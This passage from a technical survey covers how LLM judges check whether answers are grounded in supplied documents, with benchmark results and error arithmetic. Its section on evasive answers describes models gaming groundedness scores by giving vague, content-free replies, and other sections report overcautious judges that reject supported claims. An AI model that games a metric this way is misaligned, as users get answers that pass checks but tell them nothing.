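where $M(D_j, c)$ is 1 if document $D_j$ supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The rule fails when no single document is sufficient. Suppose the leaflet gives 1887 as the opening year, and a separate notice says that the tower's restaurant opened three years after the tower. Together they establish that the restaurant opened in 1890, but neither does so alone. Joining the documents into one before checking solves this, though *MiniCheck* found it unnecessary in the datasets it covered.

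Within one document, the evidence may still be spread across several sentences. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary states that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert says, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The expert disagrees only about labour, so the summary is wrong to imply disagreement about both. A judge has to combine both speakers' remarks to catch this error.

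*MiniCheck* trains its checkers on facts that take two sentences together to support. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote the two sentences, a document containing both, and a second document that leaves one of them out. The second document usually doesn't support the fact, although it looks almost the same as the first.

Chu and colleagues measured how much it helps to process sentences together. Their model, ETRACER, processes the whole answer and the whole context at once. They compared it with a version trained on the same data that processes one answer sentence and one context sentence at a time. For finding supporting sentences, F1 was 75.6 for ETRACER and 72.3 for the pairwise version, a difference that could be due to chance. When they blocked the connections between context sentences in ETRACER, its score fell to 57.5. That drop probably exaggerates the benefit, because ETRACER had learned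 to rely on those connections.

### Passages that resemble the claim

The passage most similar to a claim may contradict it. "The tower opened in 1889" differs by one digit from "The tower opened in 1887", so a similarity search finds the right line but scores it as a near-perfect match. In a subtler legal example from Trautmann and colleagues, the grounded answer is that a party must keep evidence until the case is resolved or until the party no longer has reason to expect a lawsuit. The altered answer is identical except that the second condition is that the party "files a motion to dismiss".

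In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small verifier with 1 billion parameters and sorted its mistakes by type. The most common mistake on LLM-AggreFact was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the document's, which happened in 5.3 percent of all examples. In another 4.6 percent, it failed to combine information from several sentences.

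Rao and Callison-Burch also had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the benchmark. Most explanations amounted to finding a passage that matched the claim, and very few involved checking a series of steps. They kept only the examples where GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label, about 24,100 of 30,400, which may have removed many of the harder ones. Even so, a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a judge can handle calculations.

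### Which verdicts a judge can give

*MiniCheck* uses two labels, supported and unsupported, because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses three: supported, contradictory and unverified. A judge that receives whole answers also needs a label for text that requires no support, such as greetings, so that there is a record of what it skipped.

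Two labels are also too few for claims with partial or conflicting evidence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) grades support as full, partial or none. Partial support can be common. Xie and colleagues put it at 54.7 percent of examples in WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and the sources they cite. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate verdict, "conflicting evidence", for claims that some passages support and others contradict. *MiniCheck*'s rule would pass such a claim, because it requires only one supporting document.

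*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) labels claims by whether they come from the supplied text and whether they are correct. Correct outside knowledge is "recall", and outside information that is false or contradicts the text is "hallucination". Judged against the leaflet, "named after Gustave Eiffel" is recall and "stands in Berlin" is hallucination. But "opened in 1889" fits both labels, because it is correct but contradicts the leaflet. Assigning these labels also requires a fact check, which a groundedness judge should not do.

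Pass-or-fail grading can treat "unsupported" and "contradicted" claims the same way, since both fail. But anyone repairing the answer needs to know the difference. They should change a contradicted claim to match the document. If a claim is unsupported, they can search again for evidence or delete the claim.

Merging "unsupported" and "contradicted" also hides a sign of knowledge leakage. The leaflet doesn't give the tower's location, so the correct verdict on "stands in Berlin" is "unsupported". A judge that returns "contradicted" has probably used its background knowledge that the tower is in Paris, but with only two labels its verdict would look correct.

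### Finding contradictions

ETRACER compares each answer sentence with each context sentence and labels the pair as supporting (+1), contradicting (−1) or irrelevant (0). An answer with 3 sentences and a context with 40 therefore produce 120 labels, which show which context sentences support or contradict each answer sentence.

To train and test the model, Chu and colleagues used 700 human-written answers on subjects such as medicine, finance and technology. Annotators found 4,565 supporting pairs but only 94 contradicting ones, so other annotators wrote text that produced 3,246 more. Some of these contradictions are explicit, such as a negation or a changed fact. Others are implicit, and noticing them takes reasoning. The table gives F1 scores. The prompts for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, an open model about 600 times the size of ETRACER, included seven worked examples.

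| Model | Support | Contradiction | Explicit contradictions | Implicit contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 74.5 | 89.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 78.1 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| Pairwise version of ETRACER | 72.3 | 70.0 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| ETRACER | 75.6 | 89.2 | 95.2 | 85.4 |

Reading the sentences together helped much more with contradictions than with support. Some of this gain may come from the test's design, because Chu and colleagues put each invented contradiction in its own paragraph in a new document, and ETRACER may have learned to recognise inserted paragraphs. When they shuffled the context sentences, which scatters such paragraphs, its contradiction score fell to 70.4, about the same as the pairwise version's. However, ETRACER found 18 of the 24 natural contradictions in the test set and the pairwise version found 1, so the advantage is probably not just an artefact.

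They also tested whether people benefit from seeing contradictions. Thirty participants read answers beside their sources and decided whether to include each sentence as it stood. Of the 35 sentences, 20 had both supporting and contradicting evidence, and the correct decision was to leave them out. Participants saw some answers with no highlighting, some with supporting sentences in green, and some with supporting sentences in green and contradicting sentences in red.

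| Highlighting | Contradicted sentences correctly left out |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| Support only | 23.4% |
| Support and contradiction | 51.9% |

Highlighting only the support didn't help, and it may have made readers overconfident, although the drop from 27.9 to 23.4 percent could be chance. Adding the contradictions more than doubled the share of correct decisions. The highlights came from human annotations, not from ETRACER, so the study measures how much correct labels help. A real detector's mistakes would reduce that benefit. Even with the conflict marked in red, participants included almost half of the contradicted sentences. Some may have thought the supporting evidence outweighed the conflict.

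### How much inference to allow

Deciding whether a text supports a claim always takes some background knowledge, since even recognizing a paraphrase depends on knowing what words mean. A groundedness judge needs a limit on what knowledge it may add to the text. The claims below range from one that requires only knowing a synonym to one that requires remembering a fact. The strict limit allows only language, logic, arithmetic and fixed conventions such as units and the calendar. The lenient limit also allows facts that nearly every reader knows, as long as they are not about the tower.

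| Claim | What the judge needs besides the leaflet | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three floors are open to visitors" | a synonym | supported | supported |
| "It has more than one visitor level" | logic | supported | supported |
| "It opened in the nineteenth century" | the calendar | supported | supported |
| "In 1900 it had been open for 13 years" | subtraction | supported | supported |
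| "It has been open for 139 years" | subtraction and the current year, 2026 | unsupported | supported |
| "It opened before the First World War" | the year the war began | unsupported | supported |
| "It opened a year after the dedication of the Statue of Liberty" | the year of the dedication, 1886 | unsupported | disputed |
| "It is named after Gustave Eiffel" | a fact about the tower | unsupported | unsupported |

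Both lines allow paraphrase, but judges still reject it at times. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted only 71 percent of the supported claims in WiCE, while one of its component models alone accepted 88 percent. In a sample of 30 of the system's errors on WiCE, most of the mistakes attributable to the system came from rejecting claims that reworded the source fairly or rejecting claims because a minor detail was absent. AI agents sorted these errors and nobody checked their work, so the explanation is tentative.

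**Arithmetic.** A judge that looks for the claim's numbers in the source will reject "13 years", because the leaflet contains only 1887. Hobbs and Hinson's system has such a rule. In the test, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and correctly rejected 29 unsupported ones. Supported claims were about 3.5 times as common, so the rule rejected about half a percent of each kind and probably gained little.

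**Units.** Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of a document that puts the boiling point of water at 212°F and a claim that water boils at 100°C. The conversion is

$$C = \tfrac{5}{9}(F - 32) = \tfrac{5}{9}(212 - 32) = 100,$$

so the document supports the claim. MiniCheck-7B rejected it. Rao and Callison-Burch's smaller verifier accepted it after writing out its reasoning, which first equated 100°C with 100°F and then corrected itself. The example can't show that the verifier did the conversion, because a model could also accept the claim from memory. A better test would use a document that gives 200°F, perhaps for a mountain town, and a claim of about 93°C. A judge that relied on memory would expect 100°C and might reject it.

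Whether a claim about age or what is "current" is true depends on when someone reads it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) gives the verifier a reference time and labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided at that time. With the date supplied, checking "open for 139 years" takes only subtraction, and the claim would pass under the strict line too.

**Common knowledge** is the hardest case because readers differ in what they know, as in Ding and colleagues' example of the golf fan. Almost everyone knows that 1887 came before the First World War, but fewer know when the Statue of Liberty was dedicated.

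A strict rule against using common knowledge makes verdicts easier to reproduce. Without one, verdicts depend on what the judge learned in training, and a newer judge may pass claims that an older one failed. Knowledge leakage also becomes harder to detect, because a reviewer can't tell whether the judge used the year in the leaflet or the real one from its training. For private documents, common assumptions can be wrong. Most readers would take "the first quarter" to end in March, but it ends in December at a company whose financial year starts in October.

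The argument for leniency is that strict judges fail claims they should pass. When Rao and Callison-Burch tested their verifier on scientific claims, 41.4 percent of its errors came from excessive caution. It rejected one claim about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. Hobbs and Hinson argue that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. Readers also expect useful answers to draw conclusions, and *RankJudge* counts a claim as grounded if it combines several statements, even when no single sentence contains it.

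The strict line seems the better default, provided that it allows arithmetic, units and the calendar. Much of the remaining disagreement disappears if developers add the background facts they are willing to accept to the supplied context. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Document Grounding*, for a benchmark for checking code. A correct answer may call a function from an outside library that the project's files don't define, so they added the function's documentation to the context instead of letting the judge rely on its background knowledge. Similarly, a developer could supply the start date of the First World War along with the leaflet. The judge could then pass the claim on the evidence, and anyone could see which outside facts it was allowed to use.

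### How accurate verifiers are on single claims

In 2024, *MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten existing datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The datasets cover news summaries, meetings, Wikipedia and answers to questions. *MiniCheck*'s best model, with 770 million parameters, nearly matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

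The leaderboard now includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. The table leaves it out so that the averages cover the same ten. Scores are balanced accuracy in percent. WiCE contains Wikipedia sentences, LFQA contains long answers to questions, and ExpertQA contains answers to questions written by experts.

| System | Year | Average | WiCE | LFQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 74.1 | 75.0 | 81.6 | 58.8 |
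| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 74.7 | 72.2 | 85.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 80.4 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 78.4 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 78.7 | 81.9 | 89.3 | 60.0 |

The best average has risen by only about three points in two years. On ExpertQA, scores have hardly changed and are still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Either the dataset requires a skill that no system has learned, or its labels are too inconsistent for any system to match. Small differences between the top systems also mean little. GauntletScore averaged 79.51 across all eleven datasets and nimble-v4-max averaged 79.45, but the uncertainty in GauntletScore's score alone spans about two points.

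Similar averages can hide opposite habits. Hobbs and Hinson tested their system and its three component models on the same sample of 2,992 claims:

| | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Readers A and B are commercial models that return probabilities instead of text, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model. Reader A passes about a third of unsupported claims, while Reader C passes a fifth but rejects a fifth of supported ones. The averages barely differ, but Reader C would be the better choice for cited medical reports, where a false pass does more harm.

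Prompting can also improve a judge. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies*, treat the task as a true-or-false reading test and give the model strategies that people use in exams. This used over 80 percent fewer tokens than open-ended reasoning and set a new best score on one of two benchmarks. An unofficial summary of *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* lists four checks, which the model makes in order:

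1. Does the document mention the people and things in the claim?
2. Does it explicitly support the claim's descriptions of them?
3. Does it explicitly support the relationships between them?
4. Can the model infer anything that is still unconfirmed?

"Named after Gustave Eiffel" fails the first check because the leaflet never mentions him. According to the same summary, the open model Qwen3-4B scored 75.6 percent on LLM-AggreFact when it split claims and used the checks, and 73.1 percent when it only split them. Qwen3-30B reached 76.3 percent.

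A larger model can be worse at deciding whether the evidence is enough. Pavlíček and colleagues gave judges 300 real-world claims, each with its evidence mixed among passages written for other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186, while one from the same family with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger judges in the study declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide. When the 9-billion-parameter judge ran five times on each claim, with the passages in a different order each time, its majority verdict was right on 196. So a single verdict can depend partly on the order of the passages.

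### Code, tool output and structured documents

Most of these results concern ordinary prose. Kovács and colleagues built 74,285 new examples from code, the output of developer tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. They started with correct answers and had a language model introduce small errors into about half of them, such as an invented function name or a wrong version number. The detector must mark the exact characters that the evidence doesn't support. In `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, it should mark only the invented name `set_active_device`.

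The experiment compared a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training. The scores are F1 for the marked characters.

| Source | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Software documentation | 86.6 | 66.6 |
| Wikipedia | 81.7 | 65.8 |
| Research papers | 74.9 | 60.2 |
| Tool output | 71.9 | 33.1 |
| Code | 60.2 | 17.7 |

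With a prompt written for code, gpt-oss-120b scored 21.2 on the code examples, and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 21.6. Both marked far too much, often treating correct new lines as fabricated, because a bug fix necessarily contains code that isn't in the existing files. They should have checked whether the change followed from the user's request and the surrounding code. MiniCheck-7B, which gives one verdict per answer, caught every faulty answer, but only half of the answers it rejected were faulty. Half of the test answers were faulty, so it must have rejected nearly all the test answers.

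The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because it was trained on errors produced by the same process as the test errors. Real mistakes may look different. Still, the poor results for code suggest that a judge's score on news summaries does not reliably predict how it will grade a coding assistant.

It is still unclear how well the best 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google check single claims, because few of these studies name the newest general-purpose models. The six models with the highest LLM-AggreFact leaderboard averages in Hobbs and Hinson's list include specialised 2026 models such as Cloudflare's Clef and Perplexity's Decider, but Hobbs and Hinson don't name the frontier model they tested themselves. Chu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, and Kovács and colleagues used open models.

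### How far people agree on support

All of these scores depend on human labels being correct, but annotators can disagree. In Chu and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance) of 0.87 on whether a sentence was evidence and 0.92 on whether it supported or contradicted the answer. Their task may have been easier than usual because people had written the answers from the cited documents.

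Thakur and colleagues found much less agreement between human and model grades for answers from 45 systems at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The systems used retrieval-augmented generation, answering 36 questions using retrieved passages. GPT-4o and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) graded whether the first passage cited by each sentence gave it full, partial or no support.

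Assessors and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56 percent of the 6,742 sentences that the assessors graded from scratch. Chance alone would produce about 34 percent agreement, given how often each of the three grades was used. The assessors chose "no support" for 35 percent of sentences, and GPT-4o for only 18 percent. On another 4,165 sentences, assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first, and agreement rose to 72 percent. Seeing the grade first may have prevented careless errors, but it may also have swayed the assessors.

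Another person, who saw neither grade, regraded 537 of the sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. On the sentences that the NIST assessors had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and with the assessor 31 percent of the time. That suggests that many of the original human grades were mistakes, but this is one person's opinion on a sample chosen for its difficulty. Llama 3.1 405B also tended to agree with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the same from-scratch sentences. This agreement is weaker evidence because two language models may make the same errors.

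GPT-4o and the human assessors made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it was merely on the same topic. The human assessors missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally labeled a passage as full support when it contained none, as with one cited for a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they remembered about the topic instead of the passage.

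## From claim verdicts to a grade, and how often the grade is right

After checking each claim, a judge needs a rule for combining the verdicts into a grade for the whole answer. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer fails if any material claim lacks support. Under the share rule, the grade is the percentage of claims that the supplied context supports. The answer about the Eiffel Tower, with two of its three claims supported, fails under the all-or-nothing rule and scores 67 percent under the share rule.

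### How a judge's errors add up

Suppose a judge wrongly fails a supported claim with probability *a* and wrongly passes an unsupported one with probability *b*, and its errors on different claims are independent. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a fully grounded answer with *n* claims passes only if the judge gets every claim right:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{fully grounded}) = (1-a)^n.$$

An answer with exactly one unsupported claim passes only if the judge misses that claim and makes no mistake on the others:

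$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{one unsupported claim}) = b(1-a)^{n-1}.$$

The table shows the results for *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.3.

| Claims in the answer | Fully grounded answer passes | Answer with one unsupported claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 30% |
| 5 | 90% | 28% |
| 25 | 60% | 18% |
| 100 | 13% | 4% |

A judge that correctly passes 98 percent of supported claims still fails 40 percent of fully grounded answers with 25 claims. To pass 90 percent of those answers, it could wrongly fail only about 0.4 percent of supported claims. Current judges are much less accurate. Reader A, one of the models that Hobbs and Hinson tested on single claims, wrongly failed 10.5 percent of the supported ones. At that rate, only 6 percent of fully grounded 25-claim answers would pass.

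The formula probably overstates the problem, because real errors aren't independent. A judge that misreads one passage may wrongly fail several claims that depend on it, and when errors cluster like this, the same number of them affects fewer answers.

Under the share rule, the expected score of the fully grounded answer is 98.0 percent. With one unsupported claim among the 25, it is (24 × 0.98 + 0.3)/25, or 95.3 percent. The gap between the two answers is

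$$\frac{1-a-b}{n} = \frac{0.68}{25} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 points. Chance alone moves the score of a fully grounded answer by about as much (its standard deviation is 2.8 points), so the score of a single answer says little about whether it contains an unsupported claim.

A developer could compromise by passing any answer with at most one failed claim. The fully grounded answer would then pass 91 percent of the time, but an answer with one unsupported claim would pass 71 percent of the time.

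The share rule works better for comparing systems over many answers, because the random errors average out. The all-or-nothing rule is better for deciding whether to release an answer, especially where one wrong dose or date could do harm. Its false fails are fairly easy to correct. At these error rates, the judge wrongly flags, on average, one claim for every two fully grounded 25-claim answers, and a person can recheck a flagged claim without rereading the whole answer.

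### FACTS Grounding and the choice of prompt

FACTS Grounding, the benchmark by Jacovi and colleagues, uses an all-or-nothing rule for each response and reports the percentage that pass. Its first version, from January 2025, scored each model by averaging the results of three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompt templates against human labels to choose one for each judge. The published error rates imply that the test set had 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded responses. Each cell below gives the percentage of ungrounded responses the judge passed, then the percentage of grounded responses it failed.

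| What the template asks for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 73 / 7 | 95 / 4 | 94 / 1 |
| One verdict, in the format of SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers | 89 / 1 | 94 / 1 | 98 / 1 |
| A label for each sentence, then an overall verdict | 45 / 11 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 3 |
| A separate query for each part of the response | 21 / 22 | 79 / 10 | 65 / 10 |
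| A label and an excerpt for each sentence | 47 / 31 | 69 / 4 | 53 / 12 |
| A label and an excerpt for each sentence, judged strictly | 34 / 35 | 56 / 5 | 32 / 17 |
| The strict template, plus a second query about each excerpt | 26 / 49 | 37 / 21 | 18 / 39 |

With the template for a single verdict on the whole response, the judges passed 73 to 95 percent of ungrounded responses. A single bad sentence is probably easy to miss among many good ones. For GPT-4o, the strict template with excerpts cut false passes from 94 to 32 percent but raised false fails from 1 to 17 percent. That means GPT-4o caught 38 more ungrounded responses but wrongly failed 55 more grounded ones.

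Checking in finer detail didn't always help. When the prompt asked for a label on each sentence but no excerpts, Gemini and GPT-4o still passed 87 percent of ungrounded responses. That template worked better for Claude, and Jacovi and colleagues chose it for Claude because Claude failed 35 percent of grounded responses under the strict template.

The second query gave the judge a sentence and the excerpt, and asked whether the excerpt entailed the sentence. Adding this query lowered macro-F1 for all three judges compared with the strict template alone. Sentences the judge had already marked as unsupported had no excerpt, so the query could probably overturn correct passes but not wrong fails. Rechecking only the failed sentences would instead reduce false fails and increase false passes.

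These rates are rough because so few responses were ungrounded. GPT-4o's 32 percent is 20 out of 62, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 45 percent. The reported results also slightly overstate how well the chosen templates perform, because the same responses were used to choose and evaluate them.

### What a leaderboard score means

Even with the chosen templates, the judges passed 32 to 56 percent of ungrounded responses, so a model's score is not the share of its responses that are grounded. If a share *g* of the responses is grounded, and the judge's false-fail and false-pass rates for whole responses are *F* and *P*, the expected score is

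$$s = g(1-F) + (1-g)P, \quad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{s-P}{1-F-P}.$$

The three judges gave GPT-4o's responses very different scores on the public half of the benchmark, before any adjustment for evasive answers. The formula removes nearly all of that disagreement, but some remains for OpenAI's o1-preview.

| Responses from | Judge | Published score | Estimated share grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
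| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.7% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.2% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 71.7% | 78% |
| o1-preview | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.2% | 33% |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3% | 46% |
| o1-preview | GPT-4o | 50.1% | 35% |

The judges seem to have disagreed about GPT-4o mainly because some were stricter than others. The published scores understate the difference between the two models: the average gap is 18 points in the published scores and about 40 in the corrected ones. The correction assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of errors on every model's responses. The results for o1-preview cast some doubt on that assumption.

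### The second version of FACTS Grounding

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues kept the requests and documents but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and changed the prompt slightly. They compared the judges with human labels on 320 responses, 252 grounded and 68 not.

The reported precision is the share of passed responses that are grounded, and the reported recall is the share of grounded responses that pass. We can calculate the number of errors from these. With the old prompt, GPT-5's recall was 92.86 percent, so it passed 234 of the 252 grounded responses. Its precision was 82.69 percent, so it passed 283 responses in total (234/0.8269), of which 49 were ungrounded. The same calculation gives its errors with the new prompt.

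| GPT-5 as judge | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False passes (of 68 ungrounded) | 49 | 22 |
| False fails (of 252 grounded) | 18 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.4% | 70.1% |
| Macro-F1 | 61.8% | 65.2% |

The new prompt cut false passes by more than half but nearly quadrupled false fails. Accuracy fell, while balanced accuracy and macro-F1 rose. With the new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 35 false passes and 42 false fails.

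The same change in wording can have the opposite effect on another judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 45 ungrounded responses with the old prompt and 61 with the new one, so developers need to retest a prompt whenever they change the judge.

These error rates also limit the score a model can reach. If every response were grounded, the GPT-5 judge would pass about 73 percent of them and the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge about 83 percent, an average of 78 percent. The highest grounding score Cheng and colleagues report is 74.2 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the judges' errors could account for much of the gap between that score and 100 percent.

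That limit is only approximate, because the error rates don't apply exactly to every model. At those rates, a model with no grounded responses would score about 42 percent, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 percent. The judges may be stricter on o3's responses, or some of those responses may have failed because they didn't answer the request.

### Evasive answers

A model can score well on groundedness by saying very little. The all-or-nothing rule encourages this, since an answer with one claim passes more often than an answer with 25. Asked when the Eiffel Tower opened and how many levels it has, a model could reply that it opened in the past and has visitor levels. The leaflet supports both claims, but the user learns nothing. Jacovi and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the model answers that the company "faced challenges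 in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

The filter has each judge check whether the response follows the user's instructions. The judge lists the instructions, compares the response with a baseline response, and reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. If all three judges find major issues, the response counts as a failure even if it is fully grounded. The filter reduced models' scores by 1 to 5 percent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

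The filter probably misses many evasive answers. On 450 labelled responses, the judges' macro-F1 was only 55 to 61, and requiring all three to agree removes only the clearest cases. All three judges did better when they saw the user's request without the document.

A short answer can also be correct. If a user asks who the tower is named after, and the leaflet is the only permitted source but doesn't include the name, the model should reply that the information isn't in the leaflet. A filter for evasive answers has to accept such replies. Judges often rate an unsupported answer above a correct refusal.

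### ContextualJudgeBench

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, measured that preference among several others. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of answers, each with a question or request and a document. The judge picks the better answer by applying four criteria in order:

1. Did the model refuse only when the document lacks the answer?
2. If both answers attempt the question, which one is more faithful to the document?
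3. If they are equally faithful, which one is more complete?
4. If they are equally complete, which one is more concise?

Each judge compares every pair of answers twice, with their order swapped, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times. Guessing would score 25 percent. OpenAI's o1 had the highest average, 55.3 percent. The table shows the results for faithfulness and refusals. SFRJudge-70B is the best of the models trained specifically as judges.

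| Judge | More faithful answer to a question | More faithful summary | Document has the answer | Document lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8% | 54.8% | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% | 20.4% |

o1 almost always rejected a refusal when the document contained the answer, but when the answer was missing, it consistently chose the correct refusal over an invented answer in less than half of the pairs. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges are biased towards answers with more substance. MiniCheck-7B did even worse on the pairs where refusing was correct, perhaps because a refusal contains little for the document to support.

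Judges did worse on summaries than on answers to questions. This may be because many of the question pairs matched a correct answer with one that a language model had deliberately made unfaithful, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot. All the summary pairs came from existing human annotations. The summaries also had much longer source texts, and judges generally did worse as documents and answers got longer.

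A judge can also make the correct choice for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues took six judges that explain their choices and had GPT-4o check whether each correct choice used the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only choices that used the right criterion counted as correct. Most of the wrong reasons occurred in tests of completeness and conciseness, so the faithfulness results are less affected.

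The benchmark doesn't measure false passes directly, because a judge can tell which of two answers is more faithful without deciding whether either is fully grounded.

### Showing the judge human-marked examples

Another way to improve a judge is to show it how people graded other answers based on the same document. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) call this method FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They used FaithBench, which has 75 news and encyclopedia articles, each with ten summaries from different models. People marked the unsupported or contradicted passages in each summary. To grade one summary, the judge receives the article and the other nine summaries with their annotations.

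| Judge | Best balanced accuracy without examples | With nine marked examples |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |

With examples, the small Qwen model did better than o3-mini did without them. Scores without examples were low partly because the articles in FaithBench were chosen for having divided automatic detectors. The method also raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, a collection of annotated responses, from 81.6 to 85.4 percent for answers to questions and from 75.1 to 85.1 percent for descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

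The examples probably help because models make similar mistakes about the same article, so the annotations show the judge where errors are likely. Because the method needs annotations for each article, it can rank new models on a fixed set of articles but can't grade an answer about an unannotated document, such as a user's contract.

The headline figure of 84.0 percent excludes summaries that annotators labelled "Benign". These summaries should fail because they add information that is true but not supported by the article. With o3-mini as judge, FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 Benign summaries, compared with 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors. When Tamber and colleagues offered "Benign" as a third verdict, FaithJudge used it for only 10 of the 84 and called 51 consistent with the article. Counting benign and questionable summaries as ungrounded lowers FaithJudge's balanced accuracy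 to 77.6 percent.

Tamber and colleagues also compared grading a whole summary with splitting it into claims first. Averaged over four datasets, GPT-4o scored up to 77.4 percent on whole summaries and 73.0 percent on split ones, and o3-mini scored up to 76.2 and 72.1 percent. Four of seven small specialised detectors did better with claims. The larger models' prompts differed between the two methods, so splitting may not fully explain their lower scores. In FACTS Grounding, by contrast, labelling each sentence helped GPT-4o a lot. Splitting may help less with short summaries, where a bad sentence is harder to overlook.

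### Judges released since late 2025

Several 2026 studies tested newer judges. They generally catch deliberate errors well, but some fail many supported claims.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on a long report covering 25 topics. The researchers altered about 60 percent of the report's claims, for example by changing dates, swapping cause and effect, or citing an irrelevant page. The judges then decided whether the cited web page supported each of 624 claims. The cited pages supported only 18.4 percent of the claims, about 115. A panel of six models produced the reference labels, and people reviewed all of them.

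For every type of alteration, the judges rejected at least 86 percent of altered claims on average, and they rejected nearly all of the claims that stated the opposite of the truth. But they wrongly failed 18 to 47 percent of the supported claims. We can calculate the error counts for two judges with similar F1 scores for supported claims from the published figures.

| Judge | F1 for supported claims | Supported claims wrongly failed | Unsupported claims wrongly passed |
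|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.649 | 47% | 2% |

F1 doesn't show this difference, which would matter if a developer used the judge to train another model, because a judge that wrongly fails many supported claims could teach that model to hedge or cite less. Price did not predict accuracy well. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1 for factual support, 0.750, at 49 times the cost of gpt-oss-120b, but the differences among the eight judges could be due to chance.

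At GPT-5.4-mini's false-fail rate, a fully grounded answer with 25 claims would pass the all-or-nothing rule less than 1 percent of the time. Error rates on ordinary answers may be lower, since all the tested claims came from a single report designed to be difficult.

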